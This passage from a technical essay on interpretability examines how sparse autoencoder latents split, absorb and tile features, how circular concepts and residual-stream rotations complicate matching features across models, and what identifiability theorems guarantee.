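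They tested this on two embedding models, which compute one vector for a whole text. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every wider SAE, up to 131,072 latents. The widest SAEs also kept both general and specific latents, such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". This is evidence against the idea that widening an SAE simply replaces general latents with specific ones, though the result hasn't been shown for the token-by-token activations that Leask and colleagues studied.

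Peng and colleagues also found that some general latents disappeared and then returned as SAEs got wider. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent was active on at least 88 per cent of examples for each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent was still active on all "ah" examples but on only 24 to 39 per cent of examples for the other three prefixes, which now had their own latents. At much larger widths, a latent for the whole "a" prefix returned. Those SAEs also had more active latents, and when Peng and colleagues allowed the narrow SAEs the same number, the temporary loss no longer occurred. Tight sparsity may therefore cause much of the splitting that researchers have attributed to width.

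Even a perfect SAE can't fix the directions of features that form a hierarchy. If a child feature with strength $z_c$ and direction $c$ occurs only when its parent, with strength $z_p$ and direction $p$, is also present, then

$$z_p\,p + z_c\,c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,p + z_c\,(c - \lambda p)$$

for any number $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero or positive, each latent is active on exactly the same tokens as before, but the child's direction has changed. Peng and colleagues therefore guarantee only that an SAE recovers *when* such features are active. Absorption is the case $\lambda = -1$ with equal strengths, which makes the parent's coefficient zero. Their proof excludes negative values of $\lambda$ by assuming that the child can be much stronger than the parent, which would make the parent's coefficient negative. How often absorption occurs in practice therefore depends partly on how closely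 the strengths of related features move together.

Some features may not have a fixed set of atoms. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a feature must split to keep error low when it occupies more dimensions than the number of latents that can be active at once. For example, if a feature's vectors point in every direction in a plane and only one latent can be active, keeping the squared error below 1 per cent for every vector requires 32 evenly spaced atoms.

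### Latents with the same label

Labels don't show which of these has happened. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines five latents with labels about coffee, all from one SAE on layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label and measured how active every latent was on each set, after rescaling. The latent with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five sets. On the terms chosen for "references to coffee and its cultural significance", the latent with that label scored 1.09, while the latent for "mentions of coffee and related terms" scored 4.16.

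A fifth latent, supposedly for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not activate on the word "coffee" alone but did activate after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Three latents in different layers were all labeled "references to coffee", but they activated on different words and had different effects when steered. One of them also activated on "coffin", apparently because it responded to the token "coff".

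The test used few terms and didn't check for absorption, so it can't explain the differences. But it shows that a shared label is poor evidence of a shared feature, even within one model.

### Matching one latent to several

Suppose two models are exact copies, but the first model's SAE has the atoms "animal" and "dog", while the second's has "animal" and an atom that merges "animal" and "dog". The two "animal" directions match perfectly, while "dog" has a cosine of only 0.71 with the merged atom. Comparing activations gives the opposite result, because the "dog" and merged latents are active on exactly the same tokens, while the two "animal" latents disagree on 30 per cent of animal tokens. A one-to-one matching would report a difference between identical models, and the criterion would determine which latent looked different.

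Ordinary splitting is worse for one-to-one matching. If one SAE has a "punctuation" latent and the other has three latents that each cover a third of its activity, only one of the three can be matched to it. That pair has an activation similarity of only $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$ (the average product of the two activations, divided by the square root of the product of their mean squares). A cutoff of 0.7 would therefore leave the "punctuation" latent unmatched, even though the three latents together reproduce it exactly.

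One way to handle feature splitting is to let several latents share a partner. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) describes *many-to-one matching* between two language models, which pairs each latent in the first model with its most correlated latent in the second, even if that latent is already paired with others. This handles a split in the first model, but a split in the second requires matching in the other direction. It also gives every latent in the first model a partner, even if the correlation is weak. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that one-to-one matches gave much higher similarity scores than many-to-one matches for groups of latents with related meanings, and suggests that the shared partners add noise. Part of the improvement could also come from dropping latents that have no good partner.

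Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, replace all-or-nothing matches with shares. They give each latent a mass proportional to its mean squared activation, then use *optimal transport* to move the mass of one dictionary onto the other while minimising the total dissimilarity in activations, weighted by the mass moved. The three punctuation latents would each receive a third of the original latent's mass. In the "animal" example, the shares correctly describe the absorption, as the original "animal" latent sends 70 per cent of its mass to the other "animal" latent and 30 per cent to the merged one, which also receives all the mass of "dog".

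These clean results hold when the related latents are considered alone. In a full dictionary, all latents share the same mass, in proportions that change with the text. Suvorikova and colleagues tested the method on SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds. In one pair, both latents responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The first sent 99 per cent of its mass to the second, but this made up only 55 per cent of the second's mass, so the correspondence was much closer in one direction than in the other.

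Any many-to-one method can also find a general feature where none exists. If a second model had separate features for dogs, cats and every other species, with nothing in common, their combined activity would still match the first model's "animal" latent. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that shares don't establish that latents have the same meaning or the same effect on outputs. If a real "animal" feature has split, each species latent should contain a common "animal" component, and removing that component should affect the model's behavior, as it did for "short". A match between groups of latents needs this check before it can support a claim about a shared general feature.

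### Nested dictionaries

Another option is to prevent the gaps during training. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with Matryoshka SAEs. Like ordered SAEs, these must also reconstruct each vector from only their first $m$ latents, but for just a few values of $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\big\|^2 .$$

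Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from those $m$ latents alone, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes. In the "animal" example with sizes 1 and 2, if the "animal" latent is inactive on dogs, the size-1 dictionary cannot represent them, and its average squared error is 0.6 per animal token. If the latent stays active on dogs, the error falls to 0.3. The full dictionary has no error in either case, so the nested loss is lower when the latent stays active on dogs.

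On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and about 40 active per token, nesting reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. The nested SAE needed one latent on average to detect a first letter, compared with three for the ordinary SAE. The nested SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70 per cent, down from 72) and took about 50 per cent longer to train. On most measures, nested SAEs improved or held steady as they grew wider, while other types often got worse.

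But the smallest dictionaries are narrow SAEs, so mixing correlated features can lower their loss. In the two-latent example, without a sparsity penalty, the nested loss is lowest when the "animal" atom tilts about 12 degrees towards "dog", which lets the first latent capture part of both. Nesting also does not help when a general latent and a specific one belong to the same group, because no smaller dictionary then contains the general latent without the specific one.

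Nested dictionaries would let researchers comparing models match general latents before matching more specific ones. Researchers still choose the dictionary sizes, though, and a feature that is common in one model's activations but rare in another's could be at different levels of the two dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity settings.

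## Concepts spread over many directions

Unlike "animal" and "dog" in the examples of splitting and absorption, some concepts do not seem to have a direction of their own. In several language models, the activation vectors for the seven days of the week lie near a circle in calendar order, so each day corresponds to a position in a plane. An SAE needs several latents to describe that plane, and many different sets of latents can do it equally well.

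### Features with more than one dimension

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a $p$-dimensional feature as a function that maps each input on which the feature is active to a point in $p$-dimensional space. Two unrelated one-dimensional features would together satisfy this definition, so the paper adds a condition. A feature is *reducible* if, after some rotation and shift, either its coordinates separate into two statistically independent groups, as latitude and longitude might, or some of its points lie in a lower-dimensional slice that contains none of the other points, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. Otherwise, the feature is *irreducible*.

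Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. Knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, so the two coordinates are dependent however we rotate the axes. Also, no line passes through more than two points of the circle.

Real data fit such definitions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues use two graded measures. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations. It is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

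To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped an SAE's latents by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions, rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time, and computed both measures on the resulting points. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other interpretable examples and do not know whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

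They also tested whether models use the circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?" Then they moved the point for Monday to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector.

But finding a circle doesn't show how a model calculates. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result from questions about months into ordinary addition problems, the model usually output the sum, such as 14, and never a month. The circle can still carry the starting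 month, as in the experiments of Engels and colleagues, while a different mechanism does the addition.

### Three latents on a circle

Suppose a concept's vectors are spread evenly around a unit circle centered at zero. Two latents with non-negative activations can reconstruct only the vectors in the sector between their directions, so an SAE needs at least three latents. Let the first SAE have directions $d_1, d_2, d_3$, spaced 120 degrees apart, and let the second have their opposites, $-d_1, -d_2, -d_3$. Each SAE can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly with at most two active latents.

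The second set of arrows is the first set rotated by a half turn, which maps the circle onto itself. If the encoder's rows rotate as well, the two SAEs have the same reconstruction error, average number of active latents and L1 penalty, so no amount of data can give a reason to choose one over the other.

The cosines between the two dictionaries are

$$d_i \cdot (-d_j) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } i = j,\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } i \ne j.\end{cases}$$

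The best signed cosine is therefore 0.5. Gerasimov and colleagues require a signed cosine of at least 0.7, so none of the latents match under their rule. Delisle and Tan (2026) use the same rule in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Song and colleagues' PW-MCC uses the absolute cosine, which is 1 for all three pairs, so agreement is perfect by that measure.

The perfect score is misleading too, because it pairs each latent with its opposite. With two-latent codes, $d_1$ and $-d_1$ are active together on only a third of the circle, and each is off where the other is strongest.

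Rotating the arrows by any other angle works just as well. If two training runs ended at random angles, their best signed cosine would average 0.83 and would fall below 0.7 about 24 per cent of the time, although the plane would always be the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that in a real SAE, a group of latents that are active together can keep approximately this freedom to rotate.

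Widening an SAE allows even more solutions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. The wider SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs, each with its own latents, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the center, the loss leveled off with fewer latents and the SAEs did not divide the shape into arcs like this. The weekday points in GPT-2 do vary in their distance from the center, so Michaud and colleagues leave open how much such subdivision happens in real models.

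Even a single direction can be spread over many latents. Delisle and Tan studied models in which a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along one direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct the component along that direction with one aligned latent, or with several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel. Different runs use different sets of latents. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run.

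Adding an L1 penalty raised the share of matches among those 50 from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or error. Partly aligned latents need larger total activations, so the penalty favors aligned ones. This may help explain why ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty often agree well between runs. But the penalty is the same for both sets of arrows on the circle, so it doesn't favor either set.

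### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the linear picture to curved shapes, which they call *manifolds*. They model an activation vector as a sum of points, one from each active concept's manifold:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i .$$

Here $S$ is the small set of active concepts, and each manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$ lies in a $k_i$-dimensional space, possibly shifted away from zero. For a circle, $k_i = 2$, because the circle spans two dimensions even though one number locates a point on it. If every manifold is a ray from zero, the model reduces to the usual sum of feature directions.

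An SAE *captures* a manifold if one fixed group of at most $k_i$ atoms reconstructs all the manifold's points to within a small error. Bhalla and colleagues prove that a search over the dictionary achieves this if some $k_i$ atoms span the manifold's space, the reconstruction error is low and the coherence is below $1/(2k_i - 1)$. The same coherence bound guarantees unique $k_i$-sparse codes.

The theorem allows negative coefficients, but an ordinary SAE does not. A circle around zero needs three atoms when coefficients must be non-negative, so the limit of $k_i$ atoms is slightly too strict for such SAEs.

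The alternative to capture is *tiling*, in which different latents cover different parts of the manifold. In its extreme form, *shattering*, each latent covers its own patch with little overlap. In *dilution*, several latents are active at each point and their ranges overlap heavily, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial data with 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, in 128 dimensions. Each data vector was the sum of points from four of these manifolds. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and measured how well the best few atoms rebuilt each manifold's contribution. The score peaked when about four latents could be active. With higher limits, redundant latents became active and the SAEs showed dilution.

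Even at the peak, most manifolds can't have been fully captured, because the four manifolds in a data vector need about ten dimensions in total on average, and four active latents can span at most four.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on real activations by training five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examining concepts such as age, temperature, color and year. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold needs. Allowing one extra atom for non-negative codes would not account for that gap. They conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime. For years, many SAEs had some latents that were active for years with the same last digit and others for the decade, but no single latent among these corresponded to "year".

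### Finding the latents that belong together

Before comparing whole manifolds, a researcher has to identify which latents belong to each one. Grouping latents by decoder direction, as Engels and colleagues did, works when many latents are closely spaced around a circle, because neighboring directions are then nearly parallel. It fails for the three arrows, because the cosine between any two of them is −½.

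Bhalla and colleagues use co-activation instead. For each input, they set $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it is not, and then fit an *Ising model*, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the link that remains between latents $i$ and $j$ once the states of all the others are known, and is zero if none remains. Latents that jointly capture a manifold should have positive couplings, latents that shatter it should have negative ones, and dilution should give a mixture. Strong couplings of either sign therefore suggest that latents belong together.

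On nine Llama latents, three each for colors, days and temperature, the couplings clearly separated the three concepts. So did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is, but cosine similarities between decoder vectors did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the pattern.

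Concepts that tend to occur together cause a similar problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested two other grouping methods on artificial data. When they added correlations between concepts, the share of each feature's variance that the groups recovered fell from 0.60 to 0.41 for one method and from 0.65 to 0.59 for the other.

Another approach is to put the groups into the dictionary from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, train *block-sparse featurizers*, which resemble SAEs but turn small blocks of directions on or off together. If the rows of $D_g$ are a block's directions and $z_g$ is the row of its coefficients, then for any rotation $Q$

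$$z_g D_g = (z_g Q^\top)(Q D_g),$$

so the block's axes are arbitrary and only its subspace matters. On artificial manifolds, a single block recovered 93 to 97 per cent of a feature's variance, compared with about 53 per cent for a single unit of a TopK SAE. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a supporting proof for a similar method: the paper shows that, on data from one feature, every optimal solution recovers the feature's subspace.

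Training is less reliable than this suggests. Jerpelea and Ananthram found over ten seeds that some shapes were in one block in some runs and split between two in other runs, even with the correct sparsity and ample width.

They also found a problem specific to comparing models. A *crosscoder* is an SAE trained on several models at once, with one shared code and a separate decoder for each model. In a block version trained on two artificial models, one block often held a feature found only in the first model together with an unrelated feature found only in the second. This can happen because a block has several coordinates, so one decoder can use some of them and the other decoder the rest. So a block that is active for both models is not evidence of a shared feature. Reserving some blocks for each model made these pairings much rarer.

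### Comparing subspaces

When a concept fills a plane, comparing planes avoids choosing arbitrary directions within them. *Independent subspace analysis*, which looks for independent groups of coordinates, supports this approach. According to *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, the groups can be determined only up to their order and an invertible change of coordinates within each one.

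The standard comparison uses *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span two $p$-dimensional subspaces, the singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of these angles. A common summary is the average squared cosine:

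$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{p}\,\|U^\top V\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \cos^2\theta_i .$$

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The angles do not depend on the bases, and the number of zero angles is the dimension of the intersection, as *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) explains. The two sets of three arrows span the same plane, so both angles are zero and the overlap is 1.

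This measure should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which averages $p/n$ for two random $p$-dimensional subspaces of an $n$-dimensional space. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 4-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, so chance overlap is about 0.0008. Subspaces for a model's persona, estimated from different domains such as medicine and code, had an overlap of 0.51. High overlap was not specific to personas, however, since subspaces for writing style scored 0.80 and those for topic scored 0.46.

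High overlap between two large subspaces is weak evidence that they are related, because large subspaces must overlap. Unstable latents in GPT-2 span subspaces of roughly 500 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space, and any two 500-dimensional subspaces of that space share at least 500 + 500 − 768 = 232 dimensions.

Even when two models use the same subspace, the same point in it can also mean different things in each. For example, their weekday circles can lie in the same plane even if one is rotated by a day relative to the other or has its days in a different order. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) therefore compares how a model represents the same answers in two languages by measuring both the cosine between matching answers and the overlap between the subspaces that all the answers span.

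Comparing shapes adds some of the missing information. Comparing the distances between labeled points can detect a changed order, such as when Monday is no longer next to Tuesday, but not a rotation, which leaves every distance unchanged. Whether a rotation counts as a difference between two models depends on whether their activation spaces share a set of axes.

Some evidence suggests that shapes are more stable than latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs trained on the same Llama layer. The SAEs' decoder directions and activations on random text agreed only weakly, but their activations on inputs from a single manifold agreed strongly. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because these inputs were chosen to vary mainly in one concept, and any SAE with low error must respond to that variation.

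### Which points on the shape have a meaning

A shape fitted through a few known points also includes everything between them. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" move a weekday's vector towards the previous and next day, as if the circle of weekdays represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the arcs between weekdays have any meaning in Llama 3.1 8B.

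Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but they were at most about 6 degrees for clock times, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a vector halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large changes outside the plane, in the direction that distinguishes early from late, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

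They also moved vectors around the circle at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers. The effect changed little near each day and rapidly in between, which suggests seven separate states. It changed smoothly only when they intervened near the output. Part of the stepped pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names. Gupta and colleagues also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the vectors a model normally produces.

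If the days are seven separate states, the circle example only partly applies to them. Considered alone, seven fixed points in different directions have an exact code with seven latents, one active at a time, and the $k = 1$ argument shows that this dictionary is unique. Seven exact points would also be reducible under the strict definition of Engels and colleagues, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the data. The ambiguity remains for concepts that vary continuously, which Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested.

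## Rotations and matching by direction

Separately trained models do not share a set of axes, even if their activation vectors have the same number of entries, because a model's behavior does not determine the orientation of its residual stream. If the circle representing the days of the week is rotated in one model relative to another, the rotation is therefore not necessarily a difference between the models.

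### Rotating the residual stream

Take any *orthogonal* matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. We can build a second model whose residual stream contains $Qh$ wherever the first model's contains $h$. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists the necessary changes. Each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream, such as the token embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and MLP layers, becomes $QW$. Each matrix that reads from the stream, including the one that scores possible next tokens, becomes $WQ^\top$. Since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity,

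$$(WQ^\top)(Qh) = Wh ,$$

every layer receives the same input as before, and the two models give the same output for every text.

The argument also has to cover normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer is applied to it. *RMSNorm*, the usual method in recent models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, so normalizing and rotating give the same result in either order. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. This step depends on the axes, so the gains must be merged into the matrices that multiply the result before the rotation is applied.

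The older *LayerNorm* also subtracts the mean of the entries, which gives the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ a special role, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Only rotations that preserve this direction, up to sign, leave the function unchanged. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, so it can still be rotated freely in 767 of its 768 dimensions. *SliceGPT* (2024), which uses the symmetry to compress models, removes this restriction by converting LayerNorm models to an equivalent form with RMSNorm.

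For a random rotation in 768 dimensions, the cosine between a feature's direction $d$ and its rotated counterpart $Qd$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ in absolute value. Two models with identical behavior can thus represent the same feature along nearly perpendicular directions. If we rotate an SAE's encoder, decoder and offset along with the model, its codes and reconstruction error stay the same on every token. Comparing decoder directions would suggest that the models share no features, even though every latent has an exact counterpart.

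All layers write to the same stream, so the same rotation must apply at every layer. *SliceGPT* uses different rotations at different layers, but this requires an extra matrix between layers that ordinary transformers don't have. Directions at two layers of one model therefore have common coordinates, and if two models differed only by a rotation, the matrix that aligned them at one layer would align them at every other layer.

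Comparing directions directly also makes sense between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights. Separately trained models have no such common starting point. Optimizers such as Adam adjust each coordinate's updates separately, so training may favor some axes over others, but this doesn't put the same feature on the same axis in both models.

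### Neurons and their axes

In the hidden layer of an MLP, by contrast, a rotation can change the result. A simple MLP computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU that acts on each neuron separately. If the neurons' inputs are $(1, -1)$, ReLU gives $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. No change to $W_{\text{out}}$ can correct this for every input.

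Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) note in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that swapping the incoming and outgoing connections of two neurons changes the weights but not the function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights also leaves the function unchanged. The nonlinearity therefore fixes the axes up to order and scale, just as the data fix the atoms of an identifiable dictionary.

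These axes are useful for interpretation only if individual neurons have clear roles. Arora and colleagues defended neurons on the basis of their sparsity. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata went further and argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. These figures depend on the minimum activation counted and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

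According to the essay, a neuron's apparently unrelated responses often develop by generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Image models of different sizes also show something like feature splitting. Smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. So even neurons with clear meanings may lack one-to-one partners in another model.

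A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that activates only some groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had either a single function or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance, although some were genuinely polysemantic. A judge model given a neuron's written description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

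Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output, not only what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to inputs that look unrelated but makes the same contribution, promoting the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which fits the fact that all the layers share one set of coordinates.

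The sparsity result may not mean that few neurons matter. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and reported that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. With the rise in loss held to the same 2.9 per cent limit, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. These counts don't show whether 90 per cent of neuron poles have one job, because that requires studying what the poles mean.

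Neurons can also be clear while other parts of the model use superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because compression is much more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, the neurons could provide a fixed basis, while the residual stream would still require a learned dictionary.

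Neither account provides a way to pair neurons in separately trained models. Neuron 2,760 in one model has no special relation to neuron 2,760 in another. Each neuron's output direction is also a direction in the residual stream, so comparing output directions between models has the same rotation problem as comparing SAE atoms.

### What identical outputs imply

Rotating the stream shows that models with the same outputs can have different vectors. Roeder and colleagues studied how different the vectors can be when the outputs are identical.

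Their theorem covers models that give a next token $y$ after text $x$ the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)} .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's last activation vector, and $g(y)$ is the *unembedding* of $y$, the vector used to score that token. GPT-2 and most other language models have this form. Suppose a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$ of the same dimension $n$, gives every token the same probability. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$ removes the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

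$$\big(g(a) - g(b)\big)\cdot f(x) = \big(g'(a) - g'(b)\big)\cdot f'(x) .$$

For $n$ pairs of tokens, let the columns of $L$ be the differences between the paired tokens' unembeddings in the first model, and let $L'$ be the same matrix for the second. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$ for every text $x$. If both matrices are invertible, $f(x) = A f'(x)$ with $A = (L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top$, so the models' last activation vectors differ only by an invertible linear map. The requirement that the unembeddings have $n$ linearly independent differences is part of the *diversity condition*, which a model with 768 dimensions and 50,000 tokens can easily satisfy.

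Matching two models up to an invertible linear map $A$ is a weaker guarantee than matching them up to a rotation, because $A$ can change angles. If $A$ doubles the first coordinate, the perpendicular vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ become $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. But if both models end with RMSNorm and the gains are merged into the unembeddings, all final activation vectors have almost exactly the same length. If these vectors are sufficiently varied, only an orthogonal $A$ can preserve all their lengths, so the models can differ only by a rotation.

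Roeder and colleagues also fitted a linear map between the two-dimensional vectors of two small word-prediction models trained on the same data, and the map brought the vectors close together. Agreement up to a linear map improved with more data, larger networks and further training.

#### When the conditions fail

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) removed the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. Models with identical outputs then have to agree linearly only on a subspace. For example, if a model's last activation vectors fill three dimensions but its unembedding differences lie in a plane, the component perpendicular to the plane never affects a prediction. Another model can omit that component or store something unrelated there. A direction found by an SAE may lie partly in this unconstrained space, so it may have no counterpart in another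 model, even one with identical outputs.

Marconato and colleagues nevertheless proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all models with the same outputs or in none of them. One such property is whether a linear classifier can separate texts by the model's answer to a question such as "Is the text written in English?"

Real models never have exactly equal outputs, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar representations. The paper measured closeness by *KL divergence*, which averages the difference in log-probability and gives more weight to likely tokens. In its construction, each answer has a cluster of activation vectors near its unembedding. A second model has the same clusters in a different order around the space. As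 the unembeddings get longer, both models become nearly certain of the right answer, so disagreement over the very unlikely alternatives hardly affects the divergence.

In one numerical example, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the *mean canonical correlation*, which is 1 if two sets of vectors are related by an invertible linear map, stayed at about 0.001 or below. Nielsen and colleagues saw similar reordering in image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers. The cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one training run but between cars and horses in another. The test losses were 1.18 and 1.19, but the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. However, the classifiers' outputs were not especially close, and ten classes in two dimensions leave little room for a consistent arrangement. In other experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations.

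A stricter measure of output similarity gives a positive result. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compared *logits*, the scores $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before conversion to probabilities. They proved that a small enough average squared difference in centered logits guarantees a high mean canonical correlation. KL divergence limits this squared difference only through the bound

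$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}} ,$$

where every token has a probability of at least $\tau$ in both models. If $\tau$ is one in a billion, the factor multiplying the divergence is about 1.7 trillion, so the bound is useless in practice.

These theorems apply only to the last activation vector and the unembeddings. Whether comparable results hold for intermediate layers, where researchers train most SAEs, is an open problem. Even a perfect linear relation between two models' activation vectors would not show that their SAEs had learned the same atoms.

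### Fitting a map between models

In practice, researchers estimate the relation between two models from data. They run the same text through both and collect pairs of activation vectors $(x_i, y_i)$, then find a matrix $M$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \|y_i - Mx_i\|^2 .$$

If $M$ may be any matrix, this is ordinary linear regression. If $M$ must be orthogonal, it is the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*, which also has an exact solution. With the vectors as the columns of $X$ and $Y$, the singular value decomposition $YX^\top = USV^\top$ gives $M = UV^\top$. An atom $d$ from the first model's SAE then becomes $Md$, and we can compare it with the second SAE's atoms by cosine similarity.

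A general linear map in 768 dimensions has 589,824 adjustable numbers, about twice as many as a rotation, and can send any 768 linearly independent vectors exactly to any 768 targets, even unrelated ones. If we fit one to 1,000 pairs of unrelated random vectors, it explains about 77 per cent of the variance in those pairs but none in new ones. Fitting on many tokens and testing on different text removes this false agreement.

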